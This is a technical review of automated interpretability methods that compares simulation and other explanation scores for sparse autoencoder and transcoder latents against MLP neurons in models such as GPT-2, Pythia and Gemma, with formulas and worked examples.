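# Automated interpretability scores of sparse dictionary latents compared with neurons

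## Neurons, dictionary latents and explanation scores

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal units of another neural network respond to. A researcher runs a large body of text through the network and records where a unit is active. A language model called the explainer reads some of those passages and writes a short description of what the unit responds to, such as "words for months" or "verbs of returning". A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the unit will be active in other text, and more accurate predictions give a higher score.

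Researchers first applied this process to the network's own neurons. In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and most later work builds on that pipeline, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025). Many neurons are active in several unrelated kinds of text, which a one-sentence description captures badly. Researchers therefore began to train sparse dictionaries, separate networks that re-express a model's activity using many more units, only a few of them active at a time. These units are latents, though many papers call them features. A dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 latents (*DECODE*, 2026), too many to inspect by hand. Several groups have since compared the scores of latents and neurons.

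### The MLP block

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. The running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the MLP block in its classic form:

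$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the input $x$ to a longer hidden vector. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately; in the original transformer it is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the length of the residual stream. A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector after $\sigma$. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 9,216 neurons in each block, four times the length of its residual stream.

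The same computation is a sum over neurons, which is how Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write it:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\,w_{\text{out}}^{(i)} + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, a number that changes with the text, and $w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$ is a fixed vector, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$. Most explanation scores concern only $a_i$. They test whether a description predicts when the neuron is active, not what the neuron then contributes to the model's output.

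Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, the model families in most recent comparisons, use a gated version of the block. In the notation of Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, it is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{in}}x\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron now has two input vectors in place of one. Write $g_i$ for the $i$-th entry of $W_{\text{gate}}x$ and $u_i$ for the $i$-th entry of $W_{\text{in}}x$; the activation is $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$. A common choice for $\sigma$ is Swish, which is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive and close to zero when $g$ is large and negative. The gate thus settles whether the neuron is active, and $u_i$ settles the sign. With $g_i = 3$ and $u_i = -2$ the activation is about $-5.7$; with $g_i = -3$ and the same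 $u_i$ it is about $0.3$. So a gated neuron can be strongly active in two opposite ways, and it is almost never exactly zero. Neither holds for a ReLU neuron, and both complicate the comparison with latents.

### Three things called neurons

Papers have used "neuron" for coordinates of three different vectors, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The first is the hidden activations inside the MLP block, before $W_{\text{out}}$. The second is the output of the block, after $W_{\text{out}}$. The third is the residual stream, which accumulates the outputs of all blocks so far. Strictly, only the coordinates of the hidden activations are neurons. The others are better called MLP-output coordinates and residual-stream coordinates.

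The distinction has a mathematical basis. Suppose we rotate the residual stream, replacing every vector $x$ with $Rx$ for some rotation matrix $R$, and adjust every weight matrix that reads from the stream or adds to it to compensate. With some further adjustments to the normalisation steps, the model computes the same outputs as before, but each coordinate now holds a different number. The architecture therefore gives no reason to prefer the old axes to the new ones. The same is true of MLP-output coordinates, because the block's output is in the same space.

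The trick fails inside the hidden layer because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and a 45-degree rotation then gives roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives roughly $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order changes the result, a rotated hidden layer would compute a different function. The entry-by-entry product in the gated block has the same effect. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis because the architecture makes meaningful directions more likely to line up with the axes.

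A study that scores latents against residual-stream coordinates therefore uses a baseline that there is no particular reason to expect to be interpretable. Arora and colleagues make a similar criticism of work on circuits, the small sets of units that carry out a given task. Earlier work had used MLP outputs as the neuron baseline, and switching to hidden activations shrank the circuits by a factor of about 100. That result does not concern explanation scores, but it suggests that the choice of which units to call neurons can determine the result of a comparison. Even a privileged basis only encourages each neuron to represent one thing, and nothing in the architecture forces it to.

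### Polysemanticity and superposition

A polysemantic neuron is active in several unrelated kinds of text. Barez and colleagues give a stricter formal definition, which requires that the activation be large for two distinct concepts and that interventions on it also change the model's behaviour for both. Explanation scores generally test only the first condition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study of the Pythia models in which some early-layer neurons separate a particular compound word from other word pairs that share one of its parts, but are also active on unrelated word sequences. The sum of three such neurons identifies one compound almost perfectly. A description of any one of the three must either omit some of what the neuron responds to or become a list, and both make the scorer's task harder.

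The usual explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can do so if the features' directions overlap only partly or in harmless ways, and if few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features with values $f_1$ and $f_2$ share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. When only the first is present, $h$ is positive; when only the second is present, $h$ is negative. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ then recover the two values. This fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$ if each occurs independently with probability $p$. For rare features, that probability is tiny. Three features can similarly share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A neuron in such a layer contributes to several features,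 so it looks polysemantic.

The superposition hypothesis remains unproven for large language models, and polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features lie on perpendicular directions, both rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than dimensions. A dictionary can learn directions other than the neuron axes, so it should find cleaner units than the neurons in this case too. Higher scores for latents would therefore fit either superposition or a mere rotation. If latents do not score higher, either the neurons were less polysemantic than people thought or the scores don't detect the mixing of features.

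### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one wide hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce a model's activations while using few hidden units at a time. Let $h$ be the activation vector at some chosen site, such as the residual stream or the output of an MLP block. The encoder computes the latents $z$, and the decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

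$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction which that latent adds to the reconstruction. In the canonical version, training minimises the average over a large corpus of

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

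The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity. Designers usually fix the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at unit length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening its column to match.

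The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of nonzero latents per token. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, and the canonical loss penalises the sum of the latents' absolute values instead. Later designs control L0 more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) lists the average L0 of the SAEs used on Gemma 2 9B. For those on MLP outputs, which have about 16,000 latents each, it ranges from 32 to 73 depending on the layer, so fewer than one latent in 200 is active on a typical token.

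Shi and colleagues prefer to call the dictionary's units "latents" rather than "features" because the method has not yet established that these units match the features the model actually uses.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder but a different task. An SAE on the MLP output takes that output and gives it back. A transcoder takes the input $x$ of the MLP block and predicts the output:

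$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The transcoder's loss is the squared error of that prediction plus the same sparsity penalty. A transcoder has the same formula as a classic MLP block but different weights, usually with more hidden units and far fewer of them active. For this reason, Ye and colleagues treat transcoder latents as the closest counterpart of neurons. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared the block's 9,216 neurons with a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Neurons have the advantage of reproducing the block's output exactly, because they compute it. An SAE or a transcoder only approximates its target, so a latent with an excellent description may still belong to an imperfect copy of the model.

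### Putting neurons on the same footing

A latent in these dictionaries is zero on nearly every token and, in the standard designs, never negative. A gated neuron has a positive or negative value on every token. A test of whether a unit is active on a given token therefore gives a clear answer for the latent but a rather arbitrary one for the neuron.

Top-k selection makes neuron activations sparse. On each token, it keeps the $k$ strongest neurons in the block and sets all others to zero, as a TopK SAE does with its latents, so $k$ corresponds to L0. Paulo and colleagues tried $k = 32$ and $k = 256$. Ye and colleagues mostly used $k = 10$, about one neuron in 900 for Gemma 2 2B. They also tried a variant that first multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, since a modest activation on a long vector can change the residual stream more than a large activation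 on a short one.

A top-k neuron is not quite the original neuron, because its weaker activations, which also feed into the block's output, have been removed. This leaves fewer passages for a description to cover. Whether a neuron counts as active on a token also depends on how strongly other neurons activate there. An improved score after this step therefore reflects how well a description fits the neuron's strongest activations. One argument in the neurons' favour is that a TopK SAE imposes the same competition on its latents, although the SAE could adapt to it during training and the neurons could not.

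Sign-splitting deals with the other mismatch. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two units, one for its positive and one for its negative activations, and then keep the top $k$, with $k$ around 50. Their reason lies in the formula. When the gate is wide open, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$, so the activation is close to a plain product, and a product is a difference of two squares:

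$$a_i \approx g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(u_i + g_i)^2 - (u_i - g_i)^2\big]$$

Large positive activations thus come from inputs with a large component along the sum of the neuron's two input vectors, and large negative ones from inputs with a large component along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that these two directions are approximately orthogonal, so there is little reason to expect the same kind of text to produce both large positive and large negative activations. The effects on the output also differ, since a positive activation adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it.

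A neuron can represent one feature with positive activations and another with negative ones, much like the two features that shared one number in the superposition example. Such a neuron looks polysemantic to anyone who ignores the sign, but two separate descriptions may be enough to explain it. A transcoder would use two latents for the same two features, so splitting by sign allows the neuron as many descriptions as the transcoder would get.

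### From activations to a score

Nearly all the comparisons follow the same five steps: collect activations, choose passages, write a description, predict activity from the description, and score the prediction. The version that Paulo and colleagues built at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is a good example because they report most of their choices.

They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded the activations of every latent. Even this first step affects latents and neurons differently, because some latents rarely or never fire. In their largest dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents, about 30% of the latents in an average layer were active no more than 200 times in the sample, and 15% were never active. A latent that never fires provides no passages to describe, so it tends to be left out of the average score. The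 proportions also depend on the text, and only 1% of latents never fired on a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data.

The explanation can also depend on which passages the explainer sees. Top sampling takes only those in which the unit is most active, while quantile sampling draws evenly from across its range of activation. Paulo and colleagues compare the two on a latent that responds to the word "buffer". From the top passages, the explainer described the idea of something that separates or protects. From passages across the whole range, it produced a broader description that included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this description predicted the latent's activity better. Top sampling worked better for another latent, whose top passages were plainly about food and leftovers, whereas the wider sample led the explainer to a vague remark about prepositions and articles.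 Top passages can also make a unit look more interpretable than it is. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which random directions yielded coherent-looking top examples about as often as trained neurons did.

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and wrote a short description. As Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, passages this short suit units that respond to a word or phrase much better than units that track something over several paragraphs. Some units may also have no simple description in terms of input. For example, they found a latent that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the passages that activate it share no obvious pattern.

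Then the scorer receives the description and new passages. In simulation, it predicts the unit's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the unit, and in fuzzing, whether the unit is active on the marked tokens in a passage. Both are scored by accuracy. Guessing gives a correlation near 0 but an accuracy near 0.5 when the test has equal numbers of right and wrong cases, so a correlation of 0.6 is much further above chance than an accuracy of 0.6.

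Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* that all such scores mix the interpretability of the unit with the skill of the explainer and the scorer. A low score may mean that the unit has no simple pattern, or that it has one and the explainer missed it. If explainers are better at the kind of pattern that latents tend to have, part of any gap between latents and neurons comes from the explainers rather than the units. One way to avoid this problem is the sort test, which needs no description. A judge sees example passages for two units and assigns a new passage to one of them.

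Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the field's move from neurons to learned dictionaries largely to automated interpretability scores. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, which is hard to justify if the model's own neurons would do nearly as well. How much higher do latents score than neurons in the same pipeline, and does the difference hold across models and scoring methods?

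## Simulation scores from OpenAI's neurons to open dictionaries

Simulation is the oldest of the scores in these comparisons and the most demanding for the scorer, which has to predict a number for every token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) devised it in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 was both explainer and scorer, and OpenAI released a description and a score for every neuron.

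### Predicting activity token by token

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, kept the 20 that activated it most. The explainer read some of these, with the neuron's activation listed after each token, and wrote a short description. The scorer then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage shown without activations.

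The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers. Let $a_t$ be the real activation on token $t$ and $s_t$ the predicted one, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar s$. The score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

The simulation score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when the predictions tend to be high where the unit is inactive.

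A neuron might respond to two unrelated things, the names of months and the names of metals. On the six tokens of "By late April the copper price", its activations are (0, 0, 8, 0, 6, 0). The description mentions only months, so the scorer predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0). The numerator of the correlation is about 56.7 and the denominator about 74.9, so the score is 0.76. A latent that responded only to months would have activations (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0), and the same predictions would score exactly 1. Predicting 10 where the true value is 8 does not lower the score, because correlation ignores overall scale.

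Polysemanticity on its own lowers a simulation score rather slowly, so a description that misses one of the neuron's two meanings can still score 0.76. In long text, where nearly all activations are zero, the averages hardly affect the score. If a neuron then responds equally often and equally strongly to $m$ unrelated things, and the description covers one of them perfectly, the score is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for two things and 0.5 for four.

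Correlation stands in for a more expensive test, in which the experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones inside the running model and measures how far the model's output changes. Write $m(x)$ for the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$, $m_s(x)$ for those probabilities when the predicted activations replace the real ones, and $m_\mu(x)$ for the case where the neuron's average activation replaces them on every token. The ablation score is

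$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_s(x), m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(m_\mu(x), m(x))\big]}$$

where $D$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the constant average score 0. Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy for this quantity and mostly used correlation. Later groups kept the proxy and generally dropped the test behind it.

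### Which passages to test on

The score also depends on which passages the scorer makes predictions for. Random-only scoring uses passages drawn at random from the corpus, so it measures how well the description predicts the unit in ordinary text. But most units are rarely active, and a small random sample may contain none of the activity that the description is about. Top-and-random scoring therefore mixes random passages with some that activate the unit most strongly. Bills and colleagues also used it because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that fits all its activity, and the mixed score gives some idea of how the method would perform if polysemanticity were not a problem.

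Top-and-random scores are higher partly because a unit can score very well just by being more active in some documents than in others. Suppose a unit has activations (9, 5, 7, 3) in a passage full of numbers and (0, 1, 0, 1) in an unrelated passage. Given the description "numerical text", the scorer predicts 5 for every token of the first passage and 0 for every token of the second. These predictions explain none of the variation within either passage, but their correlation with the activations over all eight tokens is 0.86.

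Even with that help, neurons scored poorly, averaging 0.147 on top-and-random scoring in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores fall further in deeper layers. Scores also fall steeply as the model under study gets larger. By the arithmetic above, if the description captured one of a neuron's meanings perfectly, the neuron would need about 45 equally strong, unrelated meanings to score this low, so polysemanticity can hardly be the whole explanation. Some neurons presumably have weak activity spread over many kinds of token, and GPT-4 may have missed a pattern in others.

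### Directions that outscore neurons

Bills and colleagues also looked for directions in the same layer that would be easier to explain than its neurons. They started from random directions, each a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. The explainer described each direction, and the scorer predicted its activations from the description. With those predictions held fixed, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is a differentiable function of the weights, so they used gradient ascent to adjust the weights and increase it. The explainer then described the new direction, and the cycle repeated.

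After this search, directions in layer 10 had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The average direction was easier to explain than about 98.5% of neurons. This was an early sign that a combination of neurons can score far higher than a single neuron. It also fits the idea that meaningful directions in the layer do not align with individual neurons.

However, the search optimises the same score that is used to report its result. Once the predictions are fixed, adjusting the weights amounts to a linear regression of those predictions on thousands of neurons. If the layer linearly encodes an easily described property, the search can find a direction for it, whether or not that direction functions as a unit in the model. The result shows that explainable directions exist but doesn't provide a complete set of them. It would also be unfair to compare 0.718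 with the score of a unit that was not selected for explainability.

Sparse autoencoders avoid this circularity because their training never involves an explanation, and any improvement in explanation scores is a by-product.

### Latents in the residual stream of Pythia-70M

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the OpenAI method to SAE latents in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their explanation scores come from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They used the larger Pythia-410M, with 410 million parameters, for a separate experiment on editing the model's behaviour. Scores depend strongly on model size, and Pythia-70M is about a twentieth the size of GPT-2 XL, so its scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

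For the main comparison, Cunningham and colleagues trained an SAE on each layer's residual stream with the canonical loss and twice as many latents as coordinates. They scored 150 of its latents against 150 units from each of four baselines:

- the coordinates of the residual stream;
- random directions;
- the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most;
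- the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the activations are least like a bell curve.

For the coordinates and the random directions, they set negative activations to zero, so that these units would be one-sided like the latents.

Cunningham and colleagues used a reduced version of the protocol from Bills and colleagues. They took one fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and rescaled each unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the description from five of the unit's 20 most active fragments. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations on five other highly active fragments and five random ones, so each score rests on only 640 tokens. They used the weaker model for scoring because the protocol needs the probabilities that the scorer assigns to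 its possible answers, which OpenAI's public interface gave for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4. They did not score units whose activation varied within fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

The latents scored well above all the baselines in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues show the averages only in charts, but they give the individual scores of the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, which is in arbitrary order.

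| GPT-4's description, abridged | Top-and-random score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| actions by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

These five latents have an average score of about 0.31, while the word "monosemantic" suggests a much closer match between latent and description. The highest-scoring description lists separate things, a digit and personal names. The lowest-scoring one is so vague that it could apply to nearly any sentence, and the scorer's guesses from it correlated slightly negatively with the latent's real activations. Five latents are too few to characterise a dictionary, but they illustrate what a simulation score of 0.2 or 0.5 means in practice.

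The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the latents scored about the same as ICA directions, and in the final layer they showed minimal improvement over the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that either SAEs may work less well in later layers, or later latents may be harder to describe from their inputs, because they build on several layers of earlier processing and because what matters about them is often their effect on the next token. GPT-4 also struggled with patterns that involve the previous or next token rather than the current one.

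A last-layer latent that the same study examines by hand gives some support to the second explanation. Its direction corresponds almost exactly to closing parentheses in the model's output vocabulary, and earlier latents for dates and acronyms feed into it. "Predicts a closing parenthesis" describes it well, but the protocol only allows descriptions of the text on which a latent is active. For this latent, such a description has to cover everything that might come before a closing parenthesis.

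### Checks on the comparison

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the scoring on random fragments alone, in case mixing top and random fragments had made the task too easy. All scores dropped considerably, but the latents still consistently beat the baselines, again most clearly in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues think this test is, if anything, unfair to latents, because they are active less often than the baseline units and a small random sample therefore contains less activation to predict.

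Another possible objection is that the latents benefit from a threshold. A PCA direction counts as active whenever the activation vector has a positive component along it, which is true for half of the space. A latent has a learned bias, in practice always negative, so it is active only when the component is large. This threshold removes a lot of low-level noise, which may be all that lowered the other directions' scores. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues allowed only the $K$ strongest PCA or ICA directions to be active at any position, with $K$ equal to the average number of active latents. The change accounted for no more than a small fraction of the latents' lead. They did not try it on the residual-stream coordinates or, in this test, on neurons.

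Latents scored about equally well in dictionaries of various sizes, including some with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions. This is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on superposition, since a dictionary that small cannot list more features than dimensions. It would fit an explanation in which the sparsity penalty finds good directions regardless of their number, and larger dictionaries find more of them. Larger dictionaries do reconstruct the activations more accurately.

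Units with skewed activations, mostly near zero with occasional high values, also tended to score better, though the correlation between skew and score was only about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this is why ICA was the best baseline. Interference from many other features should add up to roughly a bell curve, so a direction whose activations are far from bell-shaped is more likely to be a real feature.

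Residual-stream coordinates did no better than random directions in this study, as expected of axes with no privileged status, so they are a fairly weak baseline for the headline comparison. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a post from an earlier stage of the same project, had reported the more puzzling result that the coordinates in layer 2 of Pythia-70M easily beat random directions on the top-and-random score and did as well as the latents.

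The post attributes the tie to the flaw in top-and-random scoring illustrated above. Some coordinates stayed high throughout a fragment, for instance in text that was mostly numbers. A description such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" let GPT-3.5 tell the top fragments from the random ones, which was enough for a high correlation, although the description explained almost nothing about which tokens within a fragment had higher activations. With the same units, descriptions and scorer, the latents scored clearly higher on both the top and the random fragments when the correlation was calculated separately within each set.

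One group of latents, those that separately trained dictionaries had found in almost identical form, beat the coordinates on the mixed score as well. Many of them had very simple meanings, such as the word "a", or "as" in comparisons. Training may recover common, simple patterns most precisely. If so, the average over a whole dictionary would understate how well the method works on its best latents and overstate how well it works on the rest.

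### Latents against neurons in Pythia's MLP blocks

A smaller part of this work compares latents with neurons. The earlier post trained one dictionary on the hidden layer of the MLP block in layer 1, with 2,048 latents for 2,048 neurons, and scored between 40 and 150 units of each kind. The latents had clearly higher top-and-random scores than either the neurons or random directions. PCA and ICA directions did not beat the neurons, as one would expect if the neuron axes in this layer form a privileged basis. The first 30 or so principal components were highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons.

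One latent from this dictionary is more interpretable than its score suggests, because GPT-4 described it too narrowly. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign, and that description scored 0.38. In a top passage that quoted the same product at £5.99, €6.99 and $9.99, the latent's activation was 5.5 on the pound sign, 3.7 on the euro sign, 4.9 on the dollar sign and zero on everything else. If the scorer had predicted activity on the dollar sign alone, the correlation in that passage would have been about 0.55. The description "currency symbols", which captures the latent's one clear meaning, would have scored much higher.

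The post also tests whether the latents owed their lead to the bias. Without it, the latents still had clearly higher top-and-random scores than neurons and random directions. On random fragments alone, however, latents without a bias became nearly useless, while neurons and random directions with an added negative bias perhaps improved slightly. The learned directions were therefore better than the neuron axes on top-and-random scores, but much of the latents' success on random fragments depended on cutting off weak activity. Researchers can also add a threshold to neurons without further training. The post's brief attempt to do so did not close the gap in this small model, but it is the only test from this early work that treats neurons at all like latents.

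In the later paper, Cunningham and colleagues extend the comparison to the MLP block of every layer and call the outcome a mixed success. Their method found many latents that scored higher than the neurons, but it also produced many dead latents, which were never active anywhere in the corpus. Except in early layers, fewer than half the latents in a dictionary twice the size of the layer might be active often enough to receive a score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons. Using separate encoder and decoder matrices reduced the number of dead latents but did not solve the problem.

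Dead latents receive no score, so the average covers only live latents, whereas the average for neurons includes even the uninteresting ones. The live latents also capture only part of the layer's activity. Even in the residual stream, where training went better, replacing the activations of layer 2 with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity (a measure of its uncertainty about the next token) from 25 to 40. The activity a dictionary leaves out may well be the hardest to describe.

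In simulation tests on open models, latents thus score clearly higher than neurons in the strict sense in one early layer. They also score higher elsewhere, but with many latents missing, and all of these results come from a very small model. Anthropic reported its own comparison with neurons later the same year, using a variant of simulation.

### OpenAI's larger dictionaries

Dictionaries soon became much larger. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study that shares several authors with the neuron work. The largest SAE had 16 million latents. With better initialisation and an extra loss term to train dead latents, only 7% of them were dead.

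Simulation is expensive at this scale. EleutherAI later estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with earlier methods would cost about $200,000. Its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the earlier methods' rate, 16 million latents would cost roughly $2 million.

Gao and colleagues also had a more basic complaint, that simulation scores reward recall far more than precision. Recall is the share of a unit's real activity that the description predicts, and precision is the share of predicted activity that is real. Their example is a unit from the original neuron project that is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that predicts activity on every "stop" scores highly because it has perfect recall, despite its poor precision.

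Nothing in the correlation formula favours recall. If a unit is rarely active and both real and predicted activations are simply on or off, the correlation over a large body of text is approximately

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

which treats the two alike. If one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "can't", the description should score about 0.32. The bias comes from the choice of passages. The top fragments all contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", and five random fragments of 64 tokens will probably contain no "stop" of any kind, so the scorer never gets the chance to make the mistake and the score is close to 1. The more specific a unit is, the less likely a small random sample is to contain the near misses that would expose a loose description. Larger dictionaries have more specific latents, and Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as they grow.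 For a comparison with neurons, this means that a top-and-random score may flatter latents more than neurons.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions directly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They read each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all and only the text that refers to a certain concept. Even the descriptions to which OpenAI's pipeline assigned the most confidence had high error rates.

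To measure precision with less compute, Gao and colleagues replaced English descriptions with token patterns, using an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G). For each of several passages on which the latent is active, N2G finds the shortest stretch of text, ending at the active token, that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces the earlier tokens in that stretch one at a time with a blank. If the latent stays active, the pattern gets a wildcard in place of that token. Finally, N2G checks whether the latent depends on absolute position in the text. In the "stop" example, the result would be something like "don't stop" and "can't stop", with no wildcard before "stop". Gao and colleagues used up to 16 active examples to build the patterns and another 16 to measure recall.

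Patterns of this kind capture some latents much better than others. Gao and colleagues show one latent for which the pattern has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and another for which the scores are 0.06 and 0.05. In general, latents were easier to capture when the dictionary was larger and fewer latents were active at once. Recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for latents from ordinary ReLU autoencoders, and precision was only slightly lower.

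One exception was a small dictionary of 2,048 latents with 512 active on every token. N2G's patterns fit it very well because many latents were active nearly all the time, and "any token" accurately describes such a latent. N2G's precision and recall measure only whether a unit is active, not how strongly. A gated neuron is almost never exactly zero, so it would pass the same test just as easily, and the result would be equally meaningless.

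Gao and colleagues partly repaired this by testing the predicted strengths. They replaced the latents of GPT-2 small with the values the patterns predict, decoded those values back into the residual stream, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better, and the patterns explained more of the model than word-pair statistics would. This test is stricter than a correlation for each latent because it counts both missed activity and false alarms, and gives more weight to the latents that most affect the output.

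They also computed simulation-style explanation scores for 400 randomly chosen latents from each GPT-2 small dictionary. They reported difficulty seeing any trend with dictionary size or sparsity, except that the scores showed some sign of the region where latents become dense. A score that barely distinguishes dictionaries of very different quality may also be too insensitive to measure a modest gap between latents and neurons, at least with samples of this size.

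Gao and colleagues did not score neurons alongside these latents, either by simulation or by N2G. The closest they came to a neuron baseline was comparing latents with the coordinates of the residual stream, in two tests that don't use descriptions. In one, they looked for the single unit that best predicts the answer to each of 61 classification tasks, such as the sentiment of a review, and latents did better than coordinates. In the other, they removed one unit at a time and measured how many of the model's output scores changed. Removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of them, while removing a coordinate affected 60%, close to the roughly 64% expected of random numbers. Both results favour latents over coordinates, but they don't show how latents compare with the neurons inside GPT-2's MLP blocks.

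### Google DeepMind's dictionaries

Google DeepMind produced the largest set of simulation scores for an open model in this period. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE and compared it with TopK SAEs and Gated SAEs, an earlier design that also separates deciding whether a latent is active from estimating its strength. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, using Gemini Flash as both explainer and scorer.

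The three designs had nearly the same average scores, and scores varied much more among latents of the same design than between designs. Five human judges also each looked at one latent from each of 81 SAEs and decided whether it had mostly a single meaning. Their answers were distributed similarly for all three designs.

This simulation was easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because the scorer predicted activations on the same passages the explainer had used to write the description. The scorer did not see the real activations, but a description that mentioned accidental features of those passages would score higher on them than on fresh text. The absolute scores are therefore hard to compare with the Pythia scores, and the models also differ. The comparison among SAE designs is less affected, since all of them had the same advantage.

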